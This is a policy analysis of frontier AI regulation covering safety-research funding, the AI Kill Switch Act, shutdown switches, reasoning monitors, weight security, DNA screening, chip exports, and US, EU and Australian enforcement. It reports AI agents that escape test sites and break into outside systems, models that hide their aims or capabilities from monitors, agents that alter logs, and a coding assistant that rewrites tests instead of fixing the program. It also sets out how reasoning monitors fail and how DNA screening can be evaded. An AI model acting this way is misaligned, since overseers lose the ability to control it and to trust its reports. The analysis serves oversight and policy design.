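AI systems may change this by turning computing power into research. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. Two people are too few to represent the field, and the problem had a score the models could try to raise. IFP notes elsewhere that gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over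 to problems without them.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures in models. It compared the results for seven of them with ideas from 28 human researchers. This is a broader test, but it doesn't show what those people could achieve with a year and a large computing budget. If results like these hold up, the shortage of researchers will put less of a limit on what computing power can achieve, and a compute mandate will achieve more than Gan's formula implies.

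The researchers could tell when a fix worked because they were targeting known failures. They would have no visible failure to measure in a model that hides its aims until it can act on them. Even if fixes worked on ten randomly chosen failures, they could still fail on 26 percent of others, by the calculation used earlier for ten novices. The uncertainty here is larger because these ten were not a random sample of all the ways a future model could go wrong.

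Experimenters could partly test whether safety fixes generalize by hiding some faults from the researchers developing the fixes. One team would train several models with different faults and reveal only half of those faults. Another team, human or automated, would develop fixes for the known faults, and the experimenters would then check whether those fixes also worked on the hidden ones. Success would be good evidence that the methods generalize to faults people can plant, but weaker evidence about faults that arise on their own in a more capable model.

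Automated safety research is also risky because a misaligned system could leave a subtle flaw in the methods meant to control its successor, and human reviewers might miss it among thousands of experiments. Bengio and colleagues point out that people must learn to make AI systems safe before relying on powerful AI for defense. A mandate could require the company to keep enough skilled people, along with older or independently built models, to check important results.

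### Easy to start, slow to protect

Officials could start any of the four designs with existing skills, although some need more scientific judgment to run.

| Rule | What officials can count | What someone must judge | Dependence on safety science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of research budget | Spending | Which projects are about safety | Medium |
| Minimum share of compute, with publication | Computing jobs and published results | Exceptions to publication, and spillovers | Medium |
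| Levy for an independent fund | Computing power or spending | Which proposals to fund | Low to collect, medium to spend |
| Public grants | Payments | Which proposals to fund | Medium |

Setting the right amount of funding would depend heavily on safety science, because legislators would need to know how productive the research is. But a legislature could begin with a modest share, as the AI Futures Project suggests, and adjust it later.

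Funding rules are unusual because their main purpose is to produce the missing science, and they protect nobody until that science exists. A developer that spent a quarter of its computing power on safety research could still release a dangerous model the same day, and might cite the research as a reason to trust it. If Congress passed a levy in early 2027, the fund took a year to set up and its first grants ran for two years, the results would arrive in 2030, the latest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the full automation of software engineering. A compute mandate could work sooner, since the companies already have chips and researchers.

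For safety research to reduce risk, developers also have to use the results. If a safer method made a model 30 percent more expensive to run, a company in a close race might not use it unless a law, an insurer or a customer required it. Approval rules and limits on risk would give companies a reason to adopt safer methods, and better research would make those rules cheaper to follow.

A legislature could also reserve part of the money for measuring how productive the research is, for instance by paying an independent team to repeat the hidden-fault experiment every year on the newest models.

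## Required shutdown and security, and controls outside the model

While researchers work on making models safe, governments can require developers to keep a way to shut down their models and to protect the weights from theft. They can also make a catastrophe harder to cause by regulating businesses that AI companies don't control, such as DNA manufacturers, cloud providers and chip exporters. Most of these rules rely on ordinary engineering and inspection, so they can work even if nobody understands what happens inside a model.

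### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. Its duties apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little less than the threshold in the state laws. As computing gets cheaper, the number of operations needed to reach the bill's threshold would rise without a new law.

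A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the whole system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules, Roll Call reports. A company would also have 15 days from learning of a "covered incident" to report it. The bill lists four kinds:

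- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of the four can happen before anyone is hurt, so the list would give earlier warning than California's. But somebody would have to infer a system's intentions or goals from its behavior. A programming assistant that rewrites a test instead of fixing the program might count as pursuing an unintended goal, and one company might report thousands of such cases while another reports none.

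The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that an incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records for investigators. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the order would stand. By contrast, the American AI Security Act lets a developer deploy if the government's review is late.

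The emergency power has a large gap because it applies only after an incident. If a test showed that a model could help novices make a deadly virus, the Secretary could not use the power to stop the model, because it would not have hidden anything or harmed anyone.

Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for a while, though the attorney general could take it to court. The bill forgives technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that learned during an emergency that its switch did not work could avoid a penalty by repairing it within that time. Regular drills would expose such defects earlier, but the bill does not expressly require drills.

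### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. However, the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, before either company had disclosed the breach. The sponsors had apparently written most of the bill by then, which may explain why it fits the breach so poorly.

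The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the test legally ended when the agents left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the exclusion still applied.

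Broadband Breakfast also says the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while OpenAI had not released the model involved. The bill's text is less clear, because its definition of a covered company mentions offering a system to others, but its definition of a covered system does not. OpenAI already qualifies through its released models, so the department might claim authority over its unreleased ones too, though a court could reject that reading.

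The department would update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year, so it could settle the question about unreleased models without Congress. But the bill doesn't let it update the definition of an incident. Congress would have to narrow the exclusion for testing, for example by counting as an incident any event in which a system reaches a computer outside the test site without permission. Tests that stayed inside the site would remain exempt, so developers could still study dangerous behavior without reporting every result.

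### What a working switch requires

Many copies of a frontier model run on servers in several data centers. To stop it, a company has to refuse new requests, end tasks already in progress and cancel the passwords and access keys that its agents use on other companies' systems. An agent may also have started ordinary programs or scheduled jobs that continue after the model stops, so the company needs a record of what each agent has done.

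As at a test site, the controls have to be out of the model's reach, and staff with authority to use them have to be on duty at all hours. Customers also need a substitute for the model, because without one managers would hesitate to act on an uncertain alarm. If a hospital depends on the model, the company might switch the hospital to an earlier version, an option the bill tells the department to consider.

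Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a bill immediately against cyber intrusions. He also fears that companies would do no more than meet the minimum standard. His doubt about speed applies more to government orders than to the duty to maintain a shutdown switch, since a company can act before officials learn of the problem. Unannounced drills would partly address his other concern, because a company that had only filed the right documents would fail them.

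A shutdown switch controls only the copies on its owner's servers. A thief or an escaped model could copy a trillion weights (about two terabytes) in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, while the bill allows 15 days to report an incident. Shutting down every server the developer owned would not affect the copy. Published weights pose the same problem from the day of release.

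In a paper on the technical requirements for a halt, Barnett and colleagues discuss models that can run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful. They found no functional prototype in 2025. A government could instead switch off the data centers that run the copies, if it knew where they were and had authority over them, but this would also stop everything else running there.

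### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A shutdown switch is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another program can search that text for signs of deception or sabotage. A law could require developers to monitor this reasoning whenever a model does sensitive work, store the records where it can't change them, and give human reviewers the power to interrupt the model.

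Monitoring a model's written reasoning works to the extent that the model needs to write in order to think through a difficult plan. It fails if the text omits or disguises the plan. If developers penalize bad thoughts during training, the model may stop writing them down but keep the behavior. Developers could also build models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, so lawmakers can't assume that this evidence will remain available.

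A law that only required companies to run a monitor would not reveal the decline in how much sabotage the monitor catches. Suppose a company's agents do ten million tasks a day and attempt sabotage in ten of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the sabotage and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless tasks would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, nine of them real. If the agents' reasoning became less informative and the monitor caught only half of the sabotage, staff would still have about 10,000 alarms to review, and the company would still comply with the law.

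A better rule would require developers to measure how well monitoring works. Independent testers could secretly instruct a model to sabotage some tasks and count how often the monitor caught it from the reasoning alone. A developer would have to report this detection rate for each new model, and add other protections if the rate fell. The test might overstate how well monitoring works, because a model told to sabotage a task may write more openly than one pursuing its own aims. Legislators could also forbid training that rewards a model for hiding its reasoning.

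### Protecting the weights from theft

Weight security matters for almost every other rule. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals, ignore an order to shut it down and run it without a monitor. Theft by a rival state could also erase the lead a country needs to slow down safely.

The protection needed depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, describes five security levels. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the second professional hackers, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fourth the routine operations of leading state agencies. The fifth is meant to withstand most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

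A company can reach the lower levels with familiar measures, such as keeping the weights in few places, limiting access to them and requiring two people to approve a transfer. It is much harder to protect the weights from a major intelligence service, which can bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and save up unknown software flaws for one attack. Barnett and colleagues concluded in 2025 that making weight security work in practice would still take significant effort. The accidents of 2026 are indirect evidence that security is still inadequate, because companies that can't contain their own agents in a test site probably can't keep out a foreign intelligence service.

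Much of the burden of strict security is lost time, because researchers want to copy, change and inspect models freely, and security slows all three. A company that accepts the delay while its competitors don't may fall behind, which is a good reason for a common legal standard. The risk also depends largely on the company with the weakest security. If five developers each have a 5 percent yearly chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. If four of them cut their chance to 1 percent, the combined chance is still almost 9 percent, and more than half of that comes from the developer that made no improvement.

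A statute could specify the kind of attacker a developer must withstand and have government specialists test the developer's security by trying to steal a dummy set of weights. A successful theft would prove a weakness, but a failed attempt would not rule out theft by a better-funded attacker. The law could also require stronger security as models become more dangerous, with a stricter standard for a model that can automate AI research than for one that only translates documents.

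### Screening DNA orders

Most people who wanted to make a virus from its genetic code would need to buy synthetic DNA. The manufacturer can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to want the DNA. A law could require both checks. They would help whether the buyer had learned the method from an open model, a stolen one or a textbook.

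A buyer could evade screening by dividing an order among several companies, using a supplier in a country without the rule, or making the DNA on a private machine. Shared records of suspicious orders would help detect divided orders, and rules for machine makers would help with private machines. Officials could test compliance by placing decoy orders. Screening depends more on science when an order does not closely match any known danger, because the manufacturer has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

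*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on how much such measures might achieve. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming AI had reached certain abilities.

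| Situation | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4 percent |

In the influenza scenario, the two measures together removed almost 90 percent of the added risk. If the yearly chances stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12 percent without the measures and 4 percent with them. The lower figure depends on model safeguards as well as screening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* says these safeguards included a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models private and protection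 against users who try to get around refusals. A country that adopted screening but allowed open weights should not expect the full reduction.

These are only forecasts, and the forecasters have a poor record on related questions. Most of them thought AI would not match the virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

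The institute later surveyed 77 people about Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices. This time, most forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast was for 27 percent of these novices to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent.

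The later survey also casts doubt on the 1.5 percent estimate. By then AI had passed the written test, yet the median forecaster still put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. Sixty-five people answered again after seeing the trial's results, and their median fell to 0.2 percent. The groups and definitions differed somewhat, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people may react more strongly to an ability they imagine AI gaining than to one they have seen it gain.

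The case for screening doesn't depend on the exact figures, because screening costs little compared with a pandemic and also covers human-made threats that don't involve AI. The study is better evidence that specialists consider screening worthwhile than of how much it would reduce the danger.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

People who don't own AI chips can rent them from cloud companies. Governments can require these companies to verify who their large customers are, keep records and report unusually large jobs. A developer would find it hard to hide a large training run by dividing it among many providers, because the chips have to be closely connected. Copies of a finished model are much easier to spread across providers, since they don't need to run near each other.

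Identity checks could also make it harder for an escaped AI system to rent servers. The system might use a stolen identity or pay a person to open the account, but each extra step would give someone another chance to notice it.

The United States has begun to use data centers to enforce its chip restrictions. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that a Commerce Department rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a license to send certain chips to a foreign data center that provides a lot of computing power to firms based in China and some other countries. A data center operator may also need a license to start serving such a firm with chips the operator already has. To comply, data centers have to find out who is really behind an account.

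That can be difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist on November 23. A law that let providers rely on the name on the contract would do little to stop customers who hide behind a chain of shell companies, so providers would have to identify the owners and the people using the chips.

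### Chip export limits in the defense bill

By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip measures to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and try to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. Lau and colleagues earlier described an updated draft as a permanent ban. The Match Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment and require foreign suppliers to get American permission to service restricted machines they had already sold. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or keep count of them.

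A server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would mean the chip wasn't in mainland China. It would not show who was using the chip, so the controls on remote access matter too.

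In 2025, Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of location tracking built into hardware, but they considered shipment tracking ready to use. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But shortly before the measures advanced, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location software. Companies can deploy such software sooner than tracking built into hardware, but an owner who wants to deceive inspectors may be able to alter it.

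Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its shipments. If each chip were as fast as an H100 and all of them ran together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days.

Export limits could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for a slowdown at home. But they don't directly slow American developers, who compete mainly with one another. They may also push China to build its own chip industry faster and make it less willing to sign a treaty. How much the limits improve safety depends on what the United States does with the extra time. If American companies use it all to advance faster, the limits may change which country causes a catastrophe without making one less likely.

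### Repairing critical software

Governments can also reduce the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack by requiring the owners of power grids, hospitals and banks to strengthen their systems through measures such as fixing flaws promptly, keeping offline backups, putting machinery on separate networks and practising manual operation. These measures would also help against human criminals, so the money would not be wasted if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

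AI can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. If a model reports 1,000 serious flaws to a group of volunteers who can fix ten a week, the last repair will come almost two years later. A law that funds the search for flaws should therefore also fund maintainers and require owners to install the repairs. Old medical devices and factory equipment may never receive repairs, so their owners can only replace them or disconnect them from outside networks.

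The table grades the seven kinds of control on the same scale as the other rules.

| Rule | What inspectors can check now | Main weakness | Dependence on safety science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown ability | Drills on the company's servers | Copies elsewhere | Low |
| Reasoning monitors | Share of planted sabotage caught | Plans that never appear in the text | High |
| Weight security | Access records and attempted thefts | State attackers and insiders | Low |
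| DNA screening | Responses to decoy orders | Unscreened suppliers and unfamiliar sequences | Low for known dangers, medium for new ones |
| Cloud customer checks | Ownership and usage records | Shell companies | Low |
| Chip export limits | Shipments and chip locations | Smuggling and remote access | Low |
| Repair of critical software | Installed repairs and tested backups | Old equipment and too few maintainers | Low |

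The low grade for shutdown is based on the assumption that the model does not resist. If it does, the company also needs to detect the resistance before the model copies itself, and may have to rely on the monitors with the high grade to do so.

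## Which rules can be passed and enforced

Inspectors already know enough to enforce many of these rules, but a legislature must first pass the rules and fund the inspectors. Two expert surveys conducted before the incidents of 2026 produced conflicting rankings of such measures. Since then, American voters have elected a Congress more willing to regulate AI, and the European Union has begun to use unusually strong powers over frontier developers.

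### Two surveys of experts

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study, in which experts in AI technology and policy answered questions over several rounds and could revise their views after seeing the group's. The participants doubted that most measures were feasible or desirable, and they grew more skeptical about feasibility with each round. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

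*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) found much more enthusiasm. Respondents rated how well various measures would reduce four kinds of risk, and majorities favored many of the measures.

| | RAND | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 experts based in the US | 76 of 303 experts invited, from several countries |
| Date | January and February 2025 | 2024 |
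| Measures | 11 categories of law and policy | 27 precautions for developers |
| Question | Is the measure desirable and feasible? | Would it reduce risk if the law required it and a competent regulator oversaw it? |
| Highest ranked | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards | Incident reports and security information sharing; outside audits before release; risk assessments before release |
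| Lowest ranked | Mandatory audits; mandatory safety standards; government restrictions on actors | Varied with the kind of risk |

Audits by outsiders rank near the bottom of one list and near the top of the other. Between 62 and 87 percent of the respondents to Uuk and colleagues agreed that such audits would be effective, depending on the kind of risk, and almost two-thirds included them among their ten preferred measures. The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. The expected benefit of a proposed rule is roughly

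chance of passing × chance of good enforcement × risk reduction under good enforcement.

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume success on the first two factors, while RAND's participants had to consider all three. Suppose a mandatory audit would cut a risk by 20 percent if well enforced, but has a 25 percent chance of passing and then a 50 percent chance of good enforcement. Its expected reduction is 2.5 percent. A voluntary disclosure program that would cut the risk by only 4 percent, with chances of 90 and 80 percent, has a slightly higher expected reduction of 2.9 percent. If the audit's chance of passing doubled, its expected reduction would rise to 5 percent, making it the better choice. RAND's ranking could therefore go out of date after an election, although its participants also doubted that the strict rules were desirable.

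The 2024 survey is not strong evidence for strict rules either. Only a quarter of the experts invited took part, and six of the 76 participants worked in industry. The lead researcher works for the Future of Life Institute, which later organized the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. None of the four risks the survey covered was a loss of control over AI.

The answers on technical feasibility are also hard to accept. For each of the 27 measures, at most 9 percent of respondents considered it infeasible. One measure was unlearning, which later experiments reversed with a little further training. Another was "intolerable risk thresholds", set by an outside body, that would halt development. A halt is easy to order, but nobody can yet measure most of the dangers that should trigger one.

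Both surveys were finished before Illinois made annual audits compulsory in July 2026, some 17 months after RAND's last round. The Illinois requirement is consistent with the forecast about the federal government, and Romanosky and colleagues had suggested that progress might depend on the states. They also recommended legal safe harbors, which would protect researchers from lawsuits or losing their accounts when they look for dangerous flaws in good faith. A safe harbor requires almost no safety science, and a state can create one without waiting for Congress.

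### Congress after the midterm elections

In the November 3, 2026, elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They take control in January, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. President Trump remains in office. AP reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves.

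Democrats cannot pass binding rules over the president's objection without many Republican votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. To override a veto, Congress needs two-thirds of each house, which would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Sponsors could instead try to attach a rule to a bill the president wants to sign. House leaders of both parties support attaching chip export limits to the annual defense bill.

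Voters have given lawmakers a reason to try to pass AI rules. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted. But because the question combined the two, someone worried about an electricity bill could agree without having thought about engineered viruses or rogue agents. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, and on November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with data centers' effect on electricity prices. No frontier safety bill has advanced as far. In a more relevant AP-NORC poll from September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though Congress cannot infer from this which rule they would accept.

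In a legislative framework published in March, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework. A law limited to those five aims would be easier to get signed, but it would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

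Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. AI bills can fall under committees for commerce, defense, homeland security, energy and the courts, and each can delay a bill or demand changes. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept the Democratic leadership by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee with the House. Schumer has not taken a position. A new committee could bring together the few members and staff who understand frontier models, but it would speed up legislation only if it could send bills to a vote.

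The largest dispute is over preemption. Companies prefer one federal law to dozens of state laws, and Republicans have often agreed. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, unlike the July text, would override only weaker state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the start of December, and she may go ahead without him.

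The revision would turn the federal law from a limit on state rules into a minimum that states could exceed. That protects the public if Congress sets its standards too low, and it lets states react sooner to new dangers. It also removes much of what the companies hoped to gain from a federal law, so they have less reason to support the bill. If Obernolte's objections reduce Republican support for the bill, Congress may pass nothing, and the states will continue regulating alone.

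Democrats are in a good position to pass and enforce AI rules. They took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Attorneys general usually enforce state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, is moving to the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

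Narrower bills may have a better chance in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, one of two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. Courts could apply it with little new science, because a victim would have to prove a past break-in rather than a future danger. Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would make it easier to report and track flaws voluntarily. It resembles the measures that RAND's participants liked best. Neither kind of bill would stop a developer from building a dangerous model, but a company that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to isolate its tests.

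### What opponents can fairly say

Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. If lawyers, auditors and extra tests cost $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but less than 0.1 percent for one that earns $30 billion. Large developers might therefore welcome a rule that keeps competitors out. A revenue threshold like the one in the three state laws solves much of this problem, but large companies can also influence the standards. If regulators base "best practice" on what today's leaders do, a newcomer with a safer and very different design may have to copy their methods or spend years arguing for an exception.

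Rules also delay benefits. Suppose a new model would be worth $6 billion a year to its users. A 60-day review would cost them about $1 billion, and if developers released ten such models a year, the yearly loss would be about $10 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the reviews would be worthwhile only if they lowered its yearly probability by at least 0.1 percentage points. People who put the chance of a catastrophe this decade at several percent might find that reduction plausible. The skeptics in the forecasting project described earlier put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent. Someone who considers lesser catastrophes about as unlikely should reject the reviews, especially if the tests they rely on often miss dangerous models.

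Rivalry with China is a more serious objection to some rules than to others. A 60-day review postpones every release by 60 days, but the delays do not accumulate if the developer works on its next model in the meantime. The review would use up a quarter to a half of an American lead of four to eight months in public products, and little or none of the lead in companies' internal models. A halt on training adds to the delay for as long as it lasts. A reporting duty causes hardly any delay, so rivalry with China is a poor argument against it. A rule can also apply to everyone who sells in a market, wherever the developer is based. The first information requests under the EU's AI Act went to companies in Asia as well as in the US and Europe.

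Skeptics can also argue that the combined burden of many small rules is hard to see when legislators consider them one at a time. A developer that must satisfy three slightly different reporting deadlines, two audits and a federal review may assign its best safety researchers to paperwork. This is an argument for common definitions and shared reports. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois already have common definitions.

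### Enforcement in the European Union

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office began enforcing them on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

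*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a series of increasingly severe powers. The table lists them and adds which ones the Commission had used in response to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic by early December 2026.

| What the Commission can do | Used against OpenAI or Anthropic? |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Yes |
| Evaluate a model itself, with access to source code | No |
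| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
| Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

The Commission could fine a company with annual revenue of $30 billion up to $900 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding and close the matter. If a developer committed to isolating its test sites and storing logs where agents could not change them, inspectors could check that without deciding whether its models were safe.

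Officials said both companies told the Commission about their break-ins before the public learned of them (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). In August, the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). It asked the largest ones how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market.

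On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

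No fine or order has followed. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some press accounts called the requests an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Four months without a penalty is not evidence that the Commission is unwilling to impose one. Christoph points out that it opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining similar powers over online platforms, and that none of its early platform cases led to a fine in the first year. Even a large penalty that could arrive in 2028 may have little influence on a company that intends to train a stronger model in January.

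Virkkunen's account also shows a weakness in every reporting duty. She said that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission has learned of some from the press, and that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A heavier fine would give developers more reason to look for incidents, but it would not help them notice an agent that had altered the logs.

The Act may not cover a model that is still in testing. It exempts research, and some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission could also argue that a break-in shows a failure to assess risk properly. If courts reject both arguments, the Act will not have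 covered the year's most alarming incidents, because they happened before the models went on sale.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely only on developers' claims, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Until these are ready, the Commission can more easily punish a company for withholding a document than show that a safety assessment was wrong.

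Enforcement also strains relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. European officials hope that the midterm results will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach. Uuk's newsletter reports that they are pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but none of these efforts has produced a binding rule.

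### Australia's proposed regulator

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. The government did not hear about it until September. On November 10, it announced that it would legislate mandatory safety rules for every frontier developer operating in the country and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to:

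- keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt to updated standards.

There is no draft bill yet, no start date, and no definition precise enough for a company to know whether it is covered. The list includes duties that developers could meet at once and one that depends on better tests. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified evaluators would come from.

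The government has also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the break-in. One is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Courts could apply this test fairly easily to a developer that had left a test site connected to the internet. They would struggle if the harm came from a hidden goal that no known method could have revealed, because nobody could say what a reasonable step would have been.

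Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the break-in minor. The best argument that it justifies a new regulator is that the government didn't know about it for about three months, and might have been just as unaware of something worse. Enforcement may still be difficult for a country of Australia's size. A developer that found the rules too strict could stop selling there at little cost, whereas leaving the EU would be much more expensive.

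### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

Supporters of strict rules often accept weak ones as a first step. Reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers could reveal frightening behavior, which would make legislators more willing to act. A modest law also creates an office, trains its staff and settles definitions that a later law can use. A regulator that already has a list of developers and their large data centers could enforce a cap on training much sooner than one that had to find them first. Politicians who have voted for one AI law without political harm may also be more willing to vote for another.

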